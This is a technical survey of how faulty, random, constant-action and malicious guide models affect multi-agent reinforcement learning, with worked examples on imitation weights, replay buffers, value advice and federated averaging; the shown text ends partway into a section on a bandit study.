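# Faulty, random and malicious guides in multi-agent reinforcement learning with pretrained models

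## Guided learning teams and the ways a guide can be bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment. Training from scratch takes a lot of practice, so researchers sometimes let a model from an earlier training run suggest actions to the new agents. This model is called a guide (also an expert, teacher or advisor), and an agent that trains with its help is called a learner. Good suggestions can shorten training, but bad ones can cause negative transfer, in which the learner improves more slowly, or ends up worse at the task, than it would have without the guide.

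### A team of robots looking for a target

*Blockchain-assisted Demonstration Cloning for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alagha, Bentahar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search task that shows most of the basic concepts. Three robots have to find a radioactive source in a 5 by 5 kilometre area. Walls block their way and weaken their sensor readings. At every step, each robot moves in one of eight directions. An episode, or one complete attempt, ends when the team finds the source or after 100 steps. The next episode starts with the source, walls and robots in new random places.

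A robot's observation is the information it has at a given step. Here it consists of five maps: its own position, its teammates' positions, the readings so far, how often the team has visited each spot, and the walls. None of them shows the source. In such partly hidden environments, an agent usually does better if it remembers what it has already seen, as Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The maps of readings and visits supply some of that memory.

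The robot's policy takes an observation and gives each action a probability. A new policy might give all eight directions about the same probability, while a trained one might give north-east 0.9 when the readings rise that way. Learning adjusts these probabilities to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Alagha and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so finding the source sooner gives a higher return. If the reward for finding it is 1, a find 20 steps away is worth about 0.82 now and a find 60 steps away about 0.55.

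The learner uses two further quantities to determine which actions to repeat. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from its present situation under its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking that action minus this value. Suppose a robot is at the entrance to a corridor and the value is 0.60. If driving in raises the expected return to 0.70, that action has an advantage of +0.10. If turning back lowers it to 0.45, that action has an advantage of −0.15.

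All of this depends on the robots finding the source now and then. They receive a reward only when they locate it, so the reward is sparse and a new agent has to explore, that is, try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) lists balancing exploration with exploiting what the agent has already learned among the major challenges of the field. Early in training the robots move more or less at random, so most episodes may end without a reward, and an episode without a reward gives very little information about which moves were better.

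One remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the robots for intermediate progress such as getting closer to the source. Alagha and colleagues object that shaped rewards need considerable engineering and can trap the learner in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves. In the search task, for example, if the designer measures progress by straight-line distance to the source, a robot could earn reward by driving up to a wall with the source on the other side, and it would lose reward on any detour around the wall.

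### What changes when several agents learn

In the cooperative case, each robot acts on its own observation, but the whole team receives one joint reward. Each robot also has to learn while its teammates are learning, a difficulty that a single learner does not have. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on team coordination, describes how the environment appears to change from any one agent's position as its teammates update their policies. The usual convergence guarantees assume a stationary environment, so they no longer hold. Suppose one robot has learned to sweep the east because another sweeps the west. If an update sends the second robot east as well, the first robot's habit is no longer useful, and its next adjustment disrupts the second robot in turn. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) calls this cyclic co-adaptation and warns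 that it can make learning unstable.

The joint reward also does not show which robots contributed to it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. A robot that drove in circles for the whole episode receives the same reward as the one that reached the source. A third robot may have helped by ruling out an empty quarter of the area, but the reward does not identify that contribution.

A central learner that chooses every agent's move largely avoids both problems, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots that can each move in eight directions have 512 joint actions, and five have 32,768. According to Amato, the most common compromise is to use central information during training and let each agent act on its own observations afterwards. Alagha and colleagues train their search team this way, and each robot runs its own copy of one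 policy network.

### Why a team would take a guide

Their training runs last 20 million steps, which is at least 200,000 search episodes. Training for that long once might be acceptable, but Castagna points out that even a slight change to a task often invalidates what an agent has learned, so adding a fourth robot or an extra wall could mean starting again. Somebody may already have a model that searches well in a simpler version of the area. If that model suggests some of the moves early in training, the robots should find the source more often and so get more rewards to learn from.

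The teacher-student scheme behind this idea comes from *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), in which a trained agent watches a new one learn and has a limited number of chances to tell it which action to take. Torrey and Taylor chose this form of help, called action advising, because it requires only that the two agents have the same set of actions, so the agents can differ in learning algorithm and in how they represent the environment. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) combined action advising with neural-network learners in a team. Alagha and colleagues built their method, Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning, for models that other users had trained and shared.

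### Why PPO expects the learner's own actions

Whether a learner can make good use of advice depends partly on its learning algorithm. Torrey and Taylor used Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate the return of each action and already allow for exploratory moves outside the policy, so their students could treat advice as particularly lucky exploration. Using advice is less simple with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm the search team uses.

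PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second estimator, which learns the value function. After a step the algorithm compares what the critic predicted with what happened:

δ = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

where γ is the discount factor. If the robot moves from a situation worth 0.60 to one worth 0.70 and receives no reward on the way, δ is 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60, or about 0.09. This number serves as an estimate of the advantage. A positive estimate raises the probability of the move, and a negative one lowers it.

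The method is on-policy. It averages these adjustments over a batch of experience and uses the average to estimate what the current policy would encounter if it kept running. This works if the current policy chose the actions in the batch, because each action then appears about as often as the policy would choose it.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to get several updates out of each batch without letting the policy drift too far from the one that had collected it. For every action they compute the ratio ρ, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. With A for the estimated advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

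min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is usually 0.2. The ratio starts at 1. For a move with a positive advantage the objective stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, so nothing is gained by raising the probability further on the strength of that sample. For a move with a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. Clipping mattered a great deal in their tests on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

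Suppose a guide suggests north-east when the learner's own policy gives that direction a probability of 0.01, and the robot carries it out. If the move turns out well, the clip removes the incentive to raise the probability above 0.012, so the learner learns very little from a good suggestion. If the move turns out badly, other samples in the batch, which change the same network, could still raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.05, making the ratio 5. The formula does not clip a high ratio when the advantage is negative, so this one sample would affect the policy update with five times its normal weight. A bad guide produces mostly samples of this kind. Alagha and colleagues therefore warn that learning becomes unstable when agents follow actions that are improbable under their own policies.

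*Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration* (2020) repairs the mismatch by replaying recorded actions as if the agent had happened to sample them, and using the demonstrator's probability, which is 1, as the denominator of the ratio. In the example, this makes the ratio 0.01, which is statistically correct but gives the sample a hundredth of the usual weight. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) instead keeps guided steps out of the PPO policy update and has the learner imitate them through a separate training signal.

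The on-policy requirement is not absolute either. *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) trained PPO on altered experience, in which failed attempts count as successes at whatever the agent did reach, and the agent learned better than with ordinary PPO. The paper's explanation is that its policies give every action some probability. This explanation stops applying as a policy becomes nearly deterministic, and in harder environments the agents began to forget what they had learned once they were mostly succeeding. The harm therefore probably grows as the suggested action becomes less likely under the learner's own policy.

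### Ability and intent

The early literature mostly assumed that the guide was well-meaning, but not always that it was an expert. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) deliberately stopped training their teachers after 20 episodes, long before the teachers had mastered the task, and the students still learned faster than agents without a teacher. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) is therefore slightly too strong in saying that previous work assumed optimal teachers whose students always carried out the advice. Advice designed to do damage is a different problem from advice limited by the teacher's skill.

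Ability is how well the guide's policy can perform the learner's task. Intent is the purpose of the guide's suggestions, set by its maker or by the reward in the guide's own training.

| Guide | Ability | Intent | Example in the search task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-expert | Partial | To help | A model from a one-robot search follows rising readings well but sends all three robots down the same corridor |
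| Noisy | Uneven | To help | A model usually heads for the source but in some episodes leads the robot in circles |
| Random | None | None | A model draws one of the eight directions by lot, whatever the maps show |
| Constant-action | None | None | A model suggests north at every step, even against a wall |
| Misleading | Often high | To harm | A model works out that the source lies east and suggests west |
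| Strategic | High | To harm, after a delay | A model gives good directions until the robots follow it regularly, then steers them away from the source |

Alagha and colleagues call a model an "expert" only if it was trained in exactly the same environment, and a "semi-expert" if it was trained in a similar one. Semi-experts can be as different as a model trained on a search with one wall fewer and a model that has never had a teammate. Their faulty guides are a random one, a "biased" one that always repeats the same action, and a "malicious" one that suggests the opposite of the right direction.

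An average score can hide how noisy a guide is. A model that always needs about 60 steps to find the source has the same average as one that needs 20 steps in half of its episodes and 100 in the rest. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found in Pac-Man experiments that the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a teacher's results divided by their mean, matters when choosing which policy should give advice.

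A guide usually needs ability to mislead, because it has to know the right direction to reliably suggest a wrong one. If only one of the eight directions is right, a random guide will still suggest it one time in eight, while a guide that always suggests the opposite of the right direction never will. The misleading guide's suggestions are still more informative than random ones, because anyone who knew what it was doing could reverse them.

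Ability also depends on whom the guide is advising, and when. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, teachers of a type that averages about 2,600 points advised students of a type that can reach 3,800. With well-timed advice, the students learned faster and then overtook their teachers. After that, a teacher's advice may do more harm than good, and Castagna notes that outdated advice can overwrite better behaviour that the student has found for itself. İlhan and colleagues, in their survey of single-agent work, also cite the finding that the best performers are not always the best teachers.

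Intent is harder to establish than ability. If the source lies east and the guide suggests west, any guide in the table could have made that suggestion. Even a long record may be hard to interpret. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents*, point out that a neural-network learner typically updates on a batch of experience shaped by many pieces of advice from different times, which makes it hard to tell how much each piece contributed. In a team, a fall in the joint reward might also result from a teammate's latest update rather than from the guide's advice.

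A bad guide also differs from a bad teammate. The guide affects training, and the robots no longer consult it once they search for a real source, so any harm it has done remains only in the policies they learned. A teammate that breaks down after training, such as a robot that stops in a corridor, leaves those policies unchanged but puts the other robots in a situation their training may not have prepared them for. The two roles can overlap during training. In the team of İlhan and colleagues, the agents advise one another as they learn, so each guide is also a teammate whose own policy keeps changing. A pretrained guide's policy normally stays fixed, though a strategic guide's suggestions can still change in quality from one episode to the next.

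## How a guide's influence reaches the learner

The harm a bad guide can do depends on where its output enters the training process. There are five common routes.

| Route | What the learner takes from the guide | What a bad guide corrupts | Whether the reward can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out suggestions | An action to try | The choice of experience | Yes, if the learner also tries better actions and they sometimes pay |
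| Imitation term in the loss | A target for its policy | The objective | Only in part while the term has any weight |
| Replay buffer | Recorded experience | The mix of records, and the rewards in them if someone falsifies them | Yes for honest records, slowly for false ones |
| Action values | Estimates of return | Action probabilities or the learner's own estimates | Overestimates yes, underestimates often not |
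| Averaging weights | Network parameters | The whole policy | Not in the averaging step, only in later training |

### Carrying out suggested actions

In action advising, a bad suggestion changes which experience the learner collects, but the learner still updates its policy from the genuine reward for that experience. Alagha and colleagues base their claim of resilience on this. If a misleading guide sends a robot west and the robot finds nothing, it gets no reward for going west.

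This correction works only if the learner has something better to compare with. While rewards are rare, it learns little from another failed episode. Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents that strictly follow poor advice can keep the team from exploring better states, especially early on. In their method, the learner moves its probability for the suggested action only part of the way towards the adviser's, then samples an action from the resulting policy. The method does not change the training update. However, it assumes that advisers mean well and gives more weight to those whose policies are more certain. A constant-action guide puts all its probability on one action, so it would get the highest certainty score.

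Even good advice can leave a learner with too little experience of its own. In a grid-world test in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), performance collapsed when learners could take up to 50,000 pieces of expert advice, because they no longer executed their own policies enough. The collapse was clearest with early advising, which İlhan and colleagues describe as using the whole advice budget on the first states the learner meets. A designer can limit the problem by guiding only a small share of episodes, or by rejecting suggestions that fall below an acceptance threshold.

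### Adding an imitation term to the loss

The learner can also act on its own policy throughout and train that policy to resemble the guide's. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the following loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = ordinary reinforcement learning loss + λ × H(guide, learner)

H is the cross-entropy between the two policies. It is small when the learner gives high probability to the actions the guide prefers, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much H counts. For a guide that always chooses the same action, H is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to that action.

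The imitation term in the loss favours agreement with the guide regardless of the environment's reward, so a bad guide changes the objective itself. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) proves, for a simple setting with a finite number of states, that a student trained by imitation alone converges to the teacher's policy in every state it can reach, even if the teacher is bad. If the loss also includes the environment's reward, the student learns a compromise between imitating the teacher and earning reward, which can be good or bad.

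**One agent.** Suppose an agent chooses between a good action with reward 1 and a bad action with reward 0, and a constant-action guide always names the bad one. Let b be the probability that the agent chooses the bad action. Its expected reward is 1 − b, so it maximizes

J(b) = (1 − b) + λ log b

The slope of J is

−1 + λ/b

The −1 comes from the reward and pushes b down, while the λ/b comes from the guide and pushes b up. They cancel at b = λ. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the agent settles there from any starting policy that gives both actions some probability. With λ = 0.05, the agent keeps choosing the bad action 5% of the time. More training does not help, because b = 0.05 maximizes its objective.

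**Five agents.** Now suppose five agents share a reward of 1 that they receive only if all five choose the good action. Each has the same guide and the same imitation term. When an agent chooses well, the team gets the reward only if the other four also choose well, which happens with probability (1 − b)⁴. The slope for each agent becomes

−(1 − b)⁴ + λ/b

and the team is at rest where

b(1 − b)⁴ = λ

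The left side is 0 at b = 0 and b = 1, and its maximum, at b = 0.2, is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.082. With λ = 0.1 the equation therefore has no solution. The slope is positive for every b, so the whole team moves to the bad action. With the same weight, a single agent would have lost only a tenth of its reward.

With λ = 0.05 there are two solutions, at about 0.066 and 0.41. The lower one is stable, and a team that reaches it gets the reward in about 71% of its attempts, compared with 95% for the single agent. The upper one is a tipping point. A team below it moves towards 0.066, and a team above it moves towards 1.

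A new policy with two actions usually starts near b = 0.5. There, the reward contributes −0.5⁴ = −0.0625 to the slope and the guide contributes 0.05/0.5 = +0.1. The sum is +0.0375, so the team drifts to the bad action even though a good rest point exists. For a single agent at b = 0.5, the sum is −0.9, so the agent moves away from the bad action.

The guide's term is equally strong in both cases. The team fails because its reward signal is sixteen times weaker. When one agent chooses well, at least one teammate usually does not. Starting from 0.5, five agents improve only if λ is below 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. For ten agents, the limit is about 0.001.

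A reward that requires every agent to succeed is an extreme case. In the search task, one robot can find the source alone, so the signal should weaken less as the team grows. The calculation also assumes identical agents and exact slopes, whereas real training uses noisy estimates. Even so, a weight that is harmless in single-agent tests may be too high for a team.

A learner trained on imitation and reward together may also never converge. Czarnecki and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher can distinguish two states that the student cannot, and the student's policy oscillates forever. The same could well happen in a team if the guide was trained with central information that the individual learners lack. The researchers restore convergence by adding a reward for reaching states where student and teacher agree. With a bad guide, though, the learner would then converge reliably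 to a distorted objective.

### Fading the imitation weight

Schmitt and colleagues want λ to eventually reach zero, so that the student maximizes only its own reward. In their test on 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, λ had become almost negligible after 2 billion steps. The student went on to score 56.9, compared with 39.7 for its teacher.

In the one-agent example, fading repairs the damage completely. The error equals λ, so it shrinks to 0 as λ does. A team already at the good rest point recovers in the same way. For a team that has drifted towards the bad action, everything depends on timing, because the drift reverses only once λ falls below b(1 − b)⁴ at the team's current b:

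| Probability of the bad action, b | λ must fall below | All five choose well in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 1 of 32 attempts |
| 0.7 | 0.0057 | about 1 of 410 attempts |
| 0.9 | 0.00009 | 1 of 100,000 attempts |

At b = 0.9, even removing the guide has little effect in practice. The objective is correct again, but the team almost never receives the reward that would lead it to change its behavior. The guide's influence has to fade faster than the drift occurs, or something else has to make the team explore again.

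A designer can fix the schedule in advance or tie it to results. Schmitt and colleagues train a population of agents in parallel. Periodically, each agent compares itself with another, copies the other's weights and settings (including λ) if the other is clearly better, and varies the settings slightly. If a bad guide is holding the agents back, those with a smaller λ should score higher and spread. But if every team in the population has already collapsed to a reward of 0, their scores are equal and selection can't favour a smaller λ.

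In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) reduce the guidance as the learner's reward improves and switch it off permanently once the improvement passes a threshold. This makes sense for a weak but useful teacher, but a guide that prevents improvement would keep its influence for as long as it does so. They also warn that the switch-off rule may be brittle in highly random environments.

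Their experiments also show that how well a learner recovers after guidance fades can differ between versions of the same task. The teacher was a robot-control model that succeeded in about 40% of its attempts, and the learner was a single robot arm trained with PPO. One variant imitated the teacher's movements exactly until the switch-off. In the first version of a task that involves lifting a peg upright, this variant had only 0.8% success after 2 million steps, compared with 84.8% for unguided PPO. Most of this loss was temporary, since over the whole training run the variant averaged 81.1% and unguided PPO 85.9%. The loss was much larger in the second version, where the variant averaged 45.3% and unguided PPO 76.6%.

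The learner did much better when it copied only the direction of the teacher's movements and chose their size itself. Across nine task versions, its average success at the chosen step counts was 78.1%, compared with 34.2% for unguided PPO and 35.3% for exact imitation. Even teachers with a 10% success rate sped up learning. But these teachers were weak rather than misleading, and Moroncelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least minimally reliable directions. A guide that suggests the opposite direction does not meet this condition.

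The closest example for a team is *Language-Driven Policy Distillation for Cooperative Driving in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Its learners are vehicles that must merge from a ramp into traffic. The teacher combines the language model GPT-4o with tools that check for conflicts between vehicles. The imitation weight starts high and decays linearly, and the learners use the teacher's experience only in the first 2,000 of 20,000 training episodes.

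In the densest traffic, the students outperformed their teacher, succeeding in 87% of tests on one road layout and 67% on the other, compared with the teacher's 58% and 30%. But each vehicle also received its own reward for avoiding collisions, keeping up speed, keeping its distance and merging, so it could learn that a suggestion was bad even when its teammates made mistakes. The agents in the five-agent example cannot do this. Liu and colleagues did not test a deliberately bad teacher, so their results do not show whether 2,000 episodes would be short enough to recover from one.

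### Filling the replay buffer

Liu and colleagues also store the teacher's decisions in a buffer for later updates. A replay buffer holds records of past experience, each containing a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Off-policy algorithms such as deep Q-learning train on samples from it, so they can learn from records that another agent produced. Ba and colleagues mention methods in which whole teams share experience this way, but object that these require access to private data and a huge exchange of information.

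Honest records of bad behaviour still contain correct information. If a guide always drives north into a wall, the learner can tell from the records that driving north there earns nothing. But the records contain nothing about the other seven directions, so the learner's estimates for those are guesses until it adds experience of its own.

A guide's influence also depends on how the learner uses the buffer. Alagha and colleagues point out that some methods spend part of the training imitating the stored actions, with no reward feedback to counteract bad ones. In those phases the agent cannot tell a good demonstration from a bad one, and even a guide from a slightly different environment can make convergence difficult.

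False records are worse, because the environment never produced the rewards in them. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) count corrupted training trajectories among the data poisoning attacks in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*. In a team, very few false records may be enough to mislead the learner. In the five-agent example with b = 0.5, the good action earns an average of only 0.0625, because the other four agents rarely all choose well. The bad action earns 0. If 7% of the records of the bad action falsely show a reward of 1, its estimated return is 0.07, so it looks better than the good action. The learner's own records dilute the false ones over time, and faster if the buffer discards old entries.

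### Sending action values

A guide can also send an estimated return for every action. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner use such values even if they come from a slightly different situation. They add random noise to the values and then adjust the learner's probability for each action:

new probability = old probability + ζ × (guide's value for the action − average value)

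The average is weighted by the learner's current probabilities, and ζ (zeta) is a learning rate. A final step rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Ignoring the noise, suppose the learner gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, ζ is 0.2, and a misleading guide values the bad action at 1 and the good one at 0. The average is 0.5, so the bad action rises to 0.6 and the good one falls to 0.4. If the guide sends 10 and 0 instead, the bad action becomes almost certain. A learner that accepts values should therefore limit their size, a problem that doesn't arise when a guide only names an action, because it sends no number it could exaggerate.

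After acting, the learner in this method updates its own value estimate from the actual reward, so the advice influences which actions it tries but does not overwrite what it has learned about the returns. Ye and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier framework in which the learner uses the value it receives to update its own policy before choosing an action. Ba and colleagues judge that this earlier framework is not robust to poor advice.

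A misleading guide does more lasting damage when it causes the learner to undervalue good actions than when it causes it to overvalue bad ones. Suppose each trial moves the learner's estimate a fifth of the way towards the observed reward. A false value of 1 for a worthless action drops below 0.05 after 14 trials, and the learner will make those trials because the action looks attractive. A false low value for a good action can last much longer, since the learner has little reason to try that action.

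### Averaging model weights

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train one policy together without sharing their raw experience. In each round, a central server sends out the current policy, the agents train it in their own environments and return their changes, and the server combines them. The basic rule, federated averaging, averages each network weight across the agents. Each agent therefore acts as a guide whose changes directly alter the policy they all use.

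One bad participant among K shifts the average by a Kth of the distance between its value and the honest mean. Take eight models and look at a single weight, which is 1 in the seven honest ones:

| Value in the bad model | Average of all eight |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −7 | 0 |
| −15 | −1 |

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum that gives every participant a nonzero weight, a single participant that knows the others' contributions can set the result to any value by cancelling those contributions and adding its own target. Adding participants does not prevent this. With 100 models, the bad one would need to send −199 instead of −15 to turn the average into −1.

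The averaging step doesn't use the environment's reward. Honest agents can repair some of the damage when they next train locally, but the server then averages the bad model in again.

Averaging also requires every model to have the same architecture, because the server combines weights position by position. The small network in Schmitt and colleagues' experiments has 2 convolutional layers and the large one has 15, so most layers of the large network have no counterpart in the small one. Imitation worked between them because it compares only the networks' action probabilities.

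Averaging the weights of two models can fail even if their architectures are identical, when the models come from separate training runs. Suppose two networks both return their input unchanged, and each has one internal unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. If the units are in opposite order, the weights are 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other. Every averaged weight is then 0, so the combined network returns 0 for any input. Federated learning reduces this problem by starting each round from a common model, but independently pretrained guides have no common starting model.

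More robust rules replace the mean with the median of each weight, or with a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values before averaging. Both would return 1 in the example with eight models. But real updates vary, so an attacker can hide harmful values within the normal range.

Fang and colleagues tested this with 30 agents, 9 of them malicious. Their attack, which changes the direction of the combined update, cut the median rule's reward in a simulated lunar landing from 219.3 to −33.3. A simpler attack also did damage. When the malicious agents acted at random during training, the trimmed mean scored 152.7 on a pendulum-balancing task, compared with 1,000 for plain averaging without an attack.

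Their remedy is to split the agents into five groups, train a separate policy in each, and combine the policies' proposed actions instead of their weights. Discrete actions are combined by majority vote. This brought the trimmed mean back to 1,000. A vote among five policies is mathematically guaranteed to withstand at most two malicious agents, but nine could be spread over all five groups. The robust rule inside each group must therefore provide much of the protection, and groups that used plain averaging did remain vulnerable.

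Alagha and colleagues compared three of the routes in a test with eight users, three of whom supplied faulty models. Learners that carried out suggestions and learned from their own rewards did better than those that alternated between reinforcement learning and pure imitation or those that averaged weights. The test put averaging at a disadvantage, because the users' environments differed and averaging had already done worse there when no model was faulty. The guides also controlled only about a tenth of the episodes, so the result gives little evidence of how learners would do if they carried out a bad guide's suggestions most of the time.

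## What random, constant-action and misleading guides do to learning

A bad guide can waste a learner's training even when the learner carries out the guide's suggestions and learns from genuine rewards. A misleading guide can also give the learner experience that makes good actions look bad. The harm depends partly on the expert rate R_E, the share of training episodes in which a guide suggests the actions. Alagha and colleagues set R_E to 0.1, and at worst their teams did about as well as the same learners trained without a guide.

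The effects appear in the learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training. In the search task, performance is the number of steps the team needs to find the source, so the curve falls as the team improves. Including episodes controlled by the guide can distort the curve. Suppose the robots need 30 steps on their own, while a bad guide controls 10% of the episodes and always reaches the 100-step limit. The average over all training episodes is then 37 steps, which makes the robots' policy look worse than it is. Alagha and colleagues avoid this distortion by regularly testing the robots using only their latest policy.

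### Random guides

An untrained policy is close to random, so early in training, episodes guided by a random policy look much like the learner's own. The learning curve should therefore stay close to the unguided baseline.

A random guide becomes a hindrance later in training. In open space, 100 random steps typically take a robot only about 10 step lengths from where it started, so the guide seldom finds a distant source that the learner could by then reach easily. If the training budget is measured in steps, as in the search task, the guide also uses a larger share of the budget than the expert rate suggests. With the figures above, the guide's episodes are 10% of the total but take 27% of the steps. At an expert rate of 0.3, they would take 59%.

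An acceptance threshold reduces this late harm. Once a learner gives north-east a probability of 0.9, the other seven directions share the remaining 0.1, so at most one of them can exceed a threshold of 0.05. Random suggestions lower the average return from most places, but because they have no consistent direction, they should rarely make the learner prefer a worse route to a better one.

### Constant-action guides and the cost in episodes

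A guide that always suggests north moves the robot in a straight line until it hits a wall, where it stays. The robot finds the source only if the source is on that line. In a task that requires two different actions, such as picking up a key and then opening a door, a constant-action guide never succeeds.

The cost is easy to estimate. Let p be the probability that an unguided episode ends in a reward. If guided episodes never do, the probability across all episodes is

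(1 − R_E) × p

so the learner needs 1/(1 − R_E) times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards. With p at 1%:

| Expert rate | Rewarded episodes per 10,000 | Episodes needed, relative to no guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

This assumes that the guide controls whole episodes, that the learner follows all its suggestions, and that the expert rate stays constant. It also assumes that the learner learns nothing, good or bad, from failed guided episodes, and that its progress depends only on the number of rewarded episodes. If so, the guide slows learning by a constant factor but doesn't change the final level of performance. At an expert rate of 0.3, a result that normally takes 100,000 episodes takes about 143,000.

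If guided episodes succeed with probability g instead of never, the overall success rate becomes (1 − R_E)p + R_E g. For a random guide early in training, g is close to p, so the overall rate barely changes. For a good guide, g may be much larger. With p at 1%, g at 40% and an expert rate of 0.1, the learner finds a reward in 4.9% of episodes, nearly five times as often as on its own. With a guide that never succeeds, used at the same rate, the learner would need only 11% more episodes to find as many rewards as it would alone. This imbalance is a good reason to try guides of unknown quality at a low rate, provided they do nothing worse than waste episodes.

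*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) explains why an agent can learn so little from an episode without a reward. The simplest policy-gradient method multiplies the change that would make each action more likely by the return that followed, so if every return is 0, the update is 0. PPO compares returns with the critic's predictions, so a failure still has some effect while the critic predicts a reward. After many failures, the critic predicts no reward and this effect disappears.

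When rewards are rarer, more policy updates also use batches that contain no reward. The search team updates its policy after each batch of 4,000 steps, or about 40 full-length episodes. With p at 1%, 33% of batches contain at least one reward. With a constant-action guide at an expert rate of 0.5, only 18% do.

Failed episodes probably harm learning, contrary to the assumption that they teach nothing. While the critic still predicts a reward, each failure lowers the probability of the repeated action, even in places where going north is correct. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added the seemingly harmless advice to go up whenever the agent is on a ladder, and learning became significantly worse. This rule was more selective than a constant-action guide because it applied only on ladders. The paper concludes that in simple environments it is often better to do without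 advice than to risk imperfect advice.

### Misleading guides

Unlike a random guide, a misleading guide can suggest the worst action every time. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) tests inaccurate teachers of this kind, whose wrong advice is the action with the lowest estimated return. The experimenters set separately how often a teacher gives advice and how often that advice is correct.

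Random and misleading guides differ most when guide and learner share control within an episode. Suppose the source lies 20 steps to the east across open ground, and the robot's own policy always drives east. The guide controls half of the steps. If it suggests random directions, they cancel out on average and the robot arrives after about 40 steps. If it suggests east one time in five and west otherwise, the robot drives east in 60% of its steps and west in 40%, so it needs about 100 steps, which is the whole episode.

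When a guide controls whole episodes, a failure uses up the same number of steps whether the guide is random or misleading, but a misleading guide can choose where the failures happen. Suppose a robot can search either a corridor, worth 0.60 if it searches properly, or a yard, worth 0.50. The robot's own policy enters the corridor in one episode out of five. In every episode the misleading guide controls, it leads the robot into the corridor and makes it turn back and forth until time runs out.

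At an expert rate of 0.1, the guide causes corridor visits in 10% of all episodes and the learner in another 18%, so the guide accounts for 36% of the visits. The average return after entering the corridor is then 0.64 × 0.60, or about 0.39. This makes the yard look better than the corridor, although every reward in the data is genuine.

The learner responds by entering the corridor less often, which further increases the guide's share of the visits. When the learner enters in only one episode out of ten, the guide accounts for 53% of the visits and the average return falls to 0.28. An acceptance threshold of 0.05 stops the guide only after the learner has almost stopped entering the corridor. Wasted episodes delay the discovery of the better route. A misleading guide can do more harm by teaching the learner to avoid that route after finding it.

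A designer could prevent this by estimating the corridor's value only from episodes the learner controlled. The malicious guide that Alagha and colleagues tested always suggested the opposite direction, so it would rarely take a robot to a promising place first. Their result at an expert rate of 0.1 therefore does not rule out harm from a guide that targets particular states.

This kind of damage can show up on a learning curve as a plateau at a worse level than the baseline, or as a loss of the team's earlier gains. It need not be permanent. In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), learners recovered from bad advice, but more slowly when the advisor had more influence at the start. In one comparison with high initial influence, the advised learners' cumulative performance was still behind an unadvised algorithm's after 300,000 episodes. Cumulative performance includes all the early losses,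 so it can stay behind even after a learner's current play has caught up.

### Mistaken and adversarial experts in a bandit problem

In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) compare an expert that makes mistakes with one that deceives. Their learner faces a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which it repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown reward distributions. It starts by treating 500 possible worlds, each with 50 actions, as equally likely.

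The learner also sees outcomes from an expert, but not the actions that produced them. It assumes that each outcome came from the best action and shifts its belief towards worlds in which the best action often produces such outcomes. Then it acts by Thompson sampling, drawing a world at random according to its beliefs and taking the action that would be best there. The researchers measure its regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action.

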